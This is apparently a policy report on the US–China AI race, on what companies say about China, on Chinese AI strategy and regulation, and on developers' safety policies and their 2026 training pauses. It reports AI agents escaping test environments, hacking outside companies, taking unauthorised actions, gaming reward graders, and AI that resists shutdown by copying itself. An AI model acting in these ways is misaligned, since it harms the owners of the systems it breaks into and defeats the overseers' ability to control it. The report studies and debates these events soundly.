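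Many governments also now pay for "sovereign AI", meaning data centres and models under their own control. In 2025, for instance, the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers trying to build AI outside the US–China rivalry. They have reason to, because even a friendly country can't count on being able to buy the best American AI. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

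In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams make the race more dangerous only if they are capable enough to threaten the leader. The allied programmes seem too far behind to do that, and some allied officials accept this. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) describes a discussion whose participants concluded that the United Kingdom could not outcompete China in AI and would do better to look for shared interests with it on safety.

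The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and Washington has used chips to draw them away from Chinese suppliers. Trump announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. In November that year the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as spreading American chips, models and data storage around the world through such exports. The sales may keep Gulf buyers loyal, but they also put more of the world's compute in places where an American law to slow development would be harder to enforce.

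### What companies say about China

In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported the story, and Transformer repeats it in an article based on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim.

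The paper traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It compares what companies told the public and the government in advertisements, white papers and hearings with the policies they sought and the people they knew in each administration. It finds that companies used the race to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation, and that the policy the race was used to support depended on which group had influence with the government. Under Biden, officials and think tanks that expected AGI soon used it to justify cutting off China's supply of chips, while under Trump, investors and companies that doubted AGI was close used it to justify selling American technology everywhere.

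A history like this can show who made an argument and who benefited, but not whether officials would have acted differently without it. The authors accept that some of the people warning about China sincerely believe what they say. They have stronger evidence that the same premise has been used to support opposite policies. Abiri's collection of the companies' submissions to the White House in March 2025 also suggests this.

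| Company | What it said about China | What it asked for | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state laws, faster data-centre construction, freer use of copyrighted data | Lower costs, fewer lawsuits, more government customers |
| Google | The world is in a "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Federal law overriding state laws on frontier models | One set of rules to follow |
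| Meta | Restrictions at home let Chinese companies get ahead | Lighter regulation | Freedom to launch products, and a defence against being broken up |
| Anthropic | China could overtake the US economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls, more energy, government testing of models | Weaker foreign competitors and more electricity |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls | Sales in a market that once supplied a fifth or more of its revenue |

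Every company drew the conclusion that suited its business. The sharpest disagreement, over chips, is between Anthropic, which buys them and competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia, which wants to sell them to those developers. Meta has held its position the longest. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when senators were questioning him about Facebook's misuse of personal data, and in August 2026 he still wanted policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

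A self-serving argument can still be right, so it helps to look at the positions companies take when they stand to lose business. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business over its limits on use, which suggests that it does not treat every national-security argument as a reason to comply. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has changed his views on the race several times. In 2017 he warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. By 2024 he wanted the democracies to scale up quickly while denying their rivals chips, and by September 2026 he wanted to slow down.

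The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls it incoherent to deny China chips while wanting an international effort to pace AI development, which would need China's cooperation. That goes too far, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while restricting trade in technology. But a company that spends years telling officials that China must not win should expect them to be suspicious when it proposes slowing down. Such rhetoric also does damage outside Washington. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of Trump's Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

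### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which a country gives up oversight now for a lead that is meant to make it secure later. Abiri argues that this works only if three premises hold, and that all three are false.

Abiri argues that it makes no sense to trade lasting safety for a few months' advantage, citing Chatbot Arena ratings in which the American lead had nearly vanished by early 2025. On more demanding tests, however, China was still seven or eight months behind in the first half of 2026. Defenders of deregulation can also reply that a short lead is enough if it comes at the right moment, for example when one side has a model that can break into the other's infrastructure. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months may even grow. Abiri is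 right that most advantages in AI disappear quickly, but one of them might still be decisive.

Regulation also has to slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri cites companies that say good governance makes their work smoother, and argues that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. Much of this evidence is about environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. But clean-air rules created demand for electric cars, while a rule requiring three months of model testing would mainly delay the developer. Abiri's point is convincing for rules about reporting, security or liability, which need not hold up research much. It is less useful to people who want a slowdown, because the rules they want are meant to delay development.

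Finally, going faster has to make the country safer overall. Abiri argues that it makes the country less safe at every stage, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then by putting biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually through AI that nobody can control. The best reply is that many of these dangers would come from foreign or open-weight models that American rules don't cover, and that the country with the best AI can use it for defence, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos. This reply works for attacks by outsiders, but not for accidents at home. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. American regulation could reduce that kind of risk whatever China does.

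Rendall and colleagues add that racing could cause a war even if nobody loses control of AI. Neither government can count the other's AI capabilities as it could count missiles, so both might go into a crisis expecting to win. A government that believed its rival was about to get far ahead might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others, partly because they don't think China is yet racing towards superintelligence.

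### How much of the pressure is commercial

Some of the people closest to the race describe it as one between American companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to the company's race with OpenAI. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed about the danger but thought the company was trying its best, as Curi, Mills and Fried report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar view, that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

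Release dates also offer some evidence that developers speed up in response to rivals. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Within two weeks Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, putting other projects on hold to improve ChatGPT, and on 11 December the company released GPT-5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic released competing coding models on the same day, 5 February 2026. Chinese companies can have this effect too. After DeepSeek's R1 drew intense attention in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

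Dates alone don't prove much, since these companies put out models so often that some releases are bound to coincide. Executives' statements at the time are more useful, and in these cases they show executives reacting to whichever competitor had just embarrassed them. That competitor is usually American, because American models are usually the closest substitutes.

Chinese competition is partly commercial. When an American start-up builds its product on a cheap Chinese open-weight model, an American developer loses a sale, and would lose it even if the two governments were on excellent terms. It is useful to distinguish this pressure, which comes through customers and investors, from pressure that comes through governments.

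Even if China had no AI industry, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for the same customers, and Gan's model of three developers shows how that could produce a dangerous race. If only one American developer existed, it would have a lead of perhaps seven or eight months over the best Chinese models and could spend some of that time on safety, which is hard to do while competing with other American developers.

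Governments could relieve the commercial pressure by slowing every domestic developer at once, and some people in the industry are asking for something like that. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two days later that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". American companies hurry more because of commercial rivalry than because of competition with China, but that competition is the bigger reason the US government does not slow them down.

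AI companies have encouraged Washington to see AI development as a contest with China. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to OpenAI's warnings in September by pointing out that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay their lobbyists to do the opposite. A developer that wants the government to slow everyone down could start by not funding campaigns against politicians who support doing so.

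## What China's government and developers are aiming for

The argument that America can't slow down because China won't depends on what China wants. Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* that many people around the AI industry who defended American strategy began by admitting they were not experts on China.

China's government doesn't seem to be taking extra risks to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States. The country's leading AI developers want to build AGI, and some now talk openly about AI that improves itself, but they have much less money and computing power than their American rivals.

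### What the state is paying for

China's AI+ directive does not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer. In an article in *People's Daily*, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean software that works in many industries.

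The government's spending fits this language. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that robotics is a major priority of the Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. VandeHei (2026) adds in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials want uses of AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

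Chips are the exception to this gradual approach. Chan calls China's effort to build its own semiconductor supply chain "Manhattan Project-like", and in the Five-Year Plan the government promises "extraordinary measures" to break through the American controls. In May 2024 the state set up the third phase of its main chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The chip effort is ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI, because domestic chips would help China train frontier models but would also run its factories and hospitals and end its dependence on decisions made in Washington.

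China's military interest in AI is also ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI. Chan says China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. But drones that recognise targets, or software that finds security flaws in a network, can be very useful to an army without being anything close to AGI. The Pentagon buys AI for similar purposes, and few people would take its contracts alone as proof that the US is racing to build superintelligence.

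In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. That may have changed, as AI has advanced a great deal since then.

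### What the developers say they want

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) have all said they are pursuing AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That post says Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. If so, they may be working towards self-improving AI without expecting the dangers that worry some of their American counterparts.

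There is less agreement in China than in Silicon Valley about how to get to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world. A country that followed their advice would spend heavily on robots, so China's spending on robotics doesn't by itself show a lack of interest in AGI.

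Some Chinese engineers also feel forced into a race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip code at DeepSeek, published a blog post predicting that AI would match that work within a year. Liu wrote that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies' models would improve anyway, and so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, which went viral in China. Liu's argument closely resembles what American researchers say about their own employers. Liu was writing about competition between companies, though, and many of DeepSeek's competitors are Chinese.

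### Unwilling or unable

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones on frontier AI. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI.

These figures are weak evidence of what the companies want, because even an ambitious company will spend little if it can't raise the money or buy the chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on other goals both to these constraints and to Beijing's priorities. The companies' behaviour suggests that the constraints are the bigger reason for them. They rented huge amounts of computing power abroad when they could, and Z.AI has had to delay a model because it didn't have enough. Chan says they also work on efficiency largely out of necessity. For example, they rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only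 some of their parameters for each piece of text and so need less computing power.

The government's choices are more revealing, because it could have done more. It could have gathered the country's scarce chips into one national project, but so far it has made no concerted move to do so. It also held up imports of Nvidia's H200s. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and believed that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else, would probably have let them in. Protecting the market for Huawei's chips makes more sense for a government planning ten years ahead. It could still be planning for a race, but a longer one than American executives describe.

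Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to rely entirely on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through the economy suits China better, because it has strong industry and plenty of specialised data. If Ng is right, China's preference for adoption is partly a result of the chip shortage. People who cite that preference as a reason to relax export controls should therefore be careful, because it might change if China had plenty of chips.

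### Rules on AI services

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards before legally launching it. Under the 2024 technical standard for this process, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The second requirement stops companies from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything, which would be useless to the businesses that Beijing wants to adopt AI.

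The standard's first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. China Media Project calls such standards "worlds away" from what Western developers mean by AI safety. The standards still give the government a working system for stopping a release, which Washington lacks. But the rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a far more capable model, or have AI work on improving itself, without filing anything under these rules.

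Regulators have since begun to deal with more autonomous systems. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). An opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, more autonomy means a greater duty of care for developers and providers (Yablonskaya, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, 2026). The State Council began work on a broader AI law in 2023, but in August 2026 a foreign ministry official said only that China was speeding up its research into legislation.

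Chinese regulators also enforce rules in campaigns that are "selective and uneven", according to *State of AI Safety in China*, a 2025 survey quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*. A campaign can be very effective while it lasts, but it is a poor way to monitor developers continuously.

### Frameworks for extreme risks

Chinese officials have talked for years about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, as saying in July 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI is a research institute that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, so it has a reason to collect encouraging statements, but later official documents also support its reading.

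In September 2024 China's internet regulator oversaw the release of a safety framework which said that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control. A second version, a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. It also warned that extremists might use AI systems to get knowledge relevant to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Among other remedies, it proposed leaving sensitive material out of the training data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this discussion perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training modern AI inevitably involves such knowledge.

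These frameworks offer guidance and don't require a company to stop training when a model becomes dangerous. The same is true of the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. It called for common technical standards and international cooperation to make AI safe, reliable and controllable, but set no limits on how capable a model could be. Earlier that year, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect the association to shape Chinese discussion of frontier risks, depending on how it handles domestic challenges and tension with other countries.

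### What the developers do about safety

Chinese developers seem to do much less safety work than these documents suggest. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each of the main companies has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a Chinese AI safety community and are looking for funding, so they have some reason to stress the shortage, but they also teach courses that employees of these companies attend.

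Reward hacking is one example of what can go wrong. Developers often train models on automatically graded tasks, and a model may learn to cheat the grader. Xiaomi published the tasks it had used to train one of its models, and about two-thirds of them leaked information through the logs that record changes to code. A model that learns to exploit such leaks gets a high score without learning to do the work, and it may cheat on other tasks too. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that companies rarely assign enough people to fixing this, partly because they think it would slow development too much. Their accounts are some of the most direct evidence that Chinese developers are racing, though they don't show whether the race is with American companies or with each other.

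Independent tests have found weak safeguards too. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models it tested. R1-0528 is now old, but in April 2026 Chan still described Chinese models as behind on resisting jailbreaks. This finding is consistent with the Chinese refusal standard, because a model can refuse a plain question and still answer a disguised one.

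American developers also have serious safety failures. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment a month before Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test environment in August 2026. Chinese companies have weaker safeguards than American ones, but neither group does enough.

### How each side reads the other

Each government tends to treat its own AI work as defensive and the other's as a threat. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for much stronger AI security. American officials give similar warnings about Chinese models. Each side can then cite the other's response as proof that it was right to worry.

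China has clearer evidence of American intentions than America has of Chinese ones. The US AI Action Plan describes a race, and *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said he still meant to outpace China. Many people in China's AI industry also distrust the American companies that warn about AI. Liu, for instance, does not want Anthropic in particular to control the most advanced systems, and would prefer them to be open and cheap for everyone. Chinese officials have dismissed American calls for a slowdown in similar terms.

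The two sides also disagree about how hard it would be to control a dangerous AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing's likely response to a rogue system as pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. A state that can do these things may be less afraid of losing control. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that anyone could simply unplug a superintelligent AI, because it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. China's confidence that it can shut a system down could make it slower to see the danger, even though the same powers would help its government deal with smaller accidents.

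Americans make a different mistake when they assume that China's leaders share Silicon Valley's ambitions. *Transformer* describes this as projecting American hopes and fears about AGI onto China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that China has no coherent official story about transformative AI yet, and that its academics and journalists pass Western ideas on to policymakers. American writing about AI can therefore affect China's goals. An essay that persuades officials in Beijing that AGI is close and hard to control might make them more careful, or it might make them hurry.

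### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh develops this worry in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter. The chapter argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story is dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. If American officials believe China is racing, they will speed up and try to hold China back. Chinese officials will then see a rival that wants permanent superiority and may decide they have to race after all.

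Part of this has arguably happened with chips. Americans now cite China's drive for self-sufficiency as a sign of its ambitions, though US export controls intensified that drive. Chan notes that China had already set a goal in 2014 of leading the world in semiconductors by 2030, so the controls did not create the drive.

Rendall and colleagues largely agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that American sales of H200s to China are hard to reconcile with an all-out race on the American side either. But the word "fiction" fits the Chinese government much better than it fits the companies. Zhipu does have plans for self-training AI, and probably would even if US officials never talked about China.

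The usual reply is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. A leader can quickly decide to race, but a rival that relied on that leader's restraint may need years to build the data centres it went without. On this view, the United States should plan for what China could do, whatever its leaders want today. Climate policy shows that Beijing's priorities can change substantially. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers came to take climate change seriously in the late 2000s and now pursue clean energy partly for that reason. Chan hopes for a similar shift towards AI safety, but Beijing could also decide to race.

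This reply justifies some caution, but less than it first appears to. A sudden decision to race would not give China more chips. Beijing could requisition those already in the country, but they are of many kinds and spread over many sites, so combining them into a single training cluster would take time and would probably be visible from outside. If the United States ignored intentions altogether, it would also have no reason to treat a cautious China differently from a reckless one. If Beijing did the same, both would race even if neither wanted to.

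Changes that would be hard to fake or hide are more useful signs. If Beijing pooled its computing power, let in every foreign chip it could get or stopped its researchers from publishing, that would suggest it had started to race. Its choices up to early December 2026 mostly suggest it had not, although its views on AI seem to be changing. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. But officials who come to believe in an intelligence explosion will have a new reason to want to get there first, as well as to fear it.

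## What developers have promised and done about slowing down

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work for safety more than once, though no law required it. Developers can therefore restrain themselves despite competition. But the slowdowns the two companies completed lasted only weeks, and both kept selling their existing models throughout. Their written safety policies also allow them to carry on if a rival does.

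### What the policies say about rivals

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As Semafor describes it, if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would stop training it unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

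In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It said it might lower its requirements if any other developer passed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the risk and press the US government for regulation.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company recommends safety measures for the whole industry, sets out a roadmap for its own work and publishes risk reports. An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders both believed it was leading the race and considered the risk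 of catastrophe significant. The appendix remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Anthropic had in effect adopted as company policy the second of the two opposed claims, that a lead gives a developer room to slow down. The drawback is that the company promises least when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, argues that responsible scaling policies never needed to be ironclad. It says governments find it easier to require a precaution that many developers have adopted or merely endorsed. GovAI, which researches AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

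OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

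The same version introduced a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

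Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Since February 2025 the company has said that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It reasons that some precautions do society much less good if only one company takes them. This provision is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't list conditions to meet first.

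### How a competitor clause weakens a promise to stop

The argument for a competitor clause is that if a rival has already released a model that can help terrorists make a weapon, a second company that withholds a similar model prevents little additional harm and loses customers. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of the race. The argument is reasonable when one bad model makes the second irrelevant. It is weaker for accidents, because each additional company training a model it can't control is another chance for something to go wrong.

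Clauses like these also let the least careful developer influence all the others. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. A second company with a clause like OpenAI's could cut its own safeguards to a little above that level, as long as it thought the overall risk would barely rise. A third could then cite both companies to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions make this harder, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

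OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, including Chinese ones. Chinese companies release open-weight models with safeguards that have tested as weaker, so a Chinese model at OpenAI's "High" level could trigger the clause. There is no sign that OpenAI has used it, and neither company cited a rival's conduct as its reason for restarting the work it paused in 2026.

### The pauses of spring and summer 2026

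Most of the 2026 slowdowns affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success. Pretraining, the earlier and usually longer stage, teaches the model to predict text.

| Developer | When | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month |
| OpenAI | By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
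| Anthropic | After incidents in July and August | Riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | From November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's April freeze began because the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It rebuilt its system for creating and reviewing tasks, and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a wider effort that began the same month. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning, and product teams paused most new features.

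The time seems to have been useful. To see what faulty tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic's review still missed some faulty tasks, which the company thinks may have contributed to its incidents that summer.

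OpenAI first paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model, which it now had to do quickly.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs and some work on Astra were continuing. OpenAI's *Pacing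 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

According to the newsletter post *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, OpenAI had never before paused training over safety on its own initiative, although it had held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and spent seven months testing GPT-4. The pause didn't keep GPT-6 Astra off the market for long. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, and that customers were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

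On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it revealed that, like OpenAI, it had paused some training. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests, and had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in another, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In response, Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pauses, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

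So Anthropic was probably pausing some of its training around the time it was saying no pause was necessary. The two aren't strictly contradictory, since it had paused certain tasks and not a whole model. But a slowdown that rivals don't know about can't reassure them or give them a reason to slow down too.

Competition also gave the companies reasons to pause. A company that can't hire good researchers will fall behind, so some restraint may help it compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause, and several of its senior safety staff had already gone. In an open letter that summer, over 1,000 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures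 Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the letter within hours, and describes them as competing to look more concerned about safety while trying not to lose customers.

### The September statements

On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. The next day Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown.

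Amodei's main new argument was that a pause would be much more useful now than in 2023, when some people were already calling for one. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Now, Amodei argues, the models themselves provide examples of how AI can go wrong. On this argument, developers can judge a pause by what they learned or fixed during it.

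No developer stopped any work as a result of Amodei's essay. Apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic made further steps depend on agreement with other companies and governments. Stephen Downes's commentary on the essay quotes the company's earlier warning that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation it wanted. OpenAI took a similar position in a policy statement, promising to work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

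The first agreement the companies signed together was much weaker and did not commit them to slowing down. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later noted that the accord also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

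### OpenAI's second pause

By the time of the accord, OpenAI had stopped training again. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The public learned of the pause only on about 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case agents had found keys that gave them access to government data but gathered only public information.

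OpenAI said it would end its pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. It did not make this depend on what Anthropic, Google or any Chinese company did. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

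On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company's annual developer conference was due to go ahead the next day, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

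Delaying a release can cost a company more than pausing research for the same length of time, because customers can immediately compare its products with a rival's. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a product on the market while it held back the improvement. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the second pause or the delay cost it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

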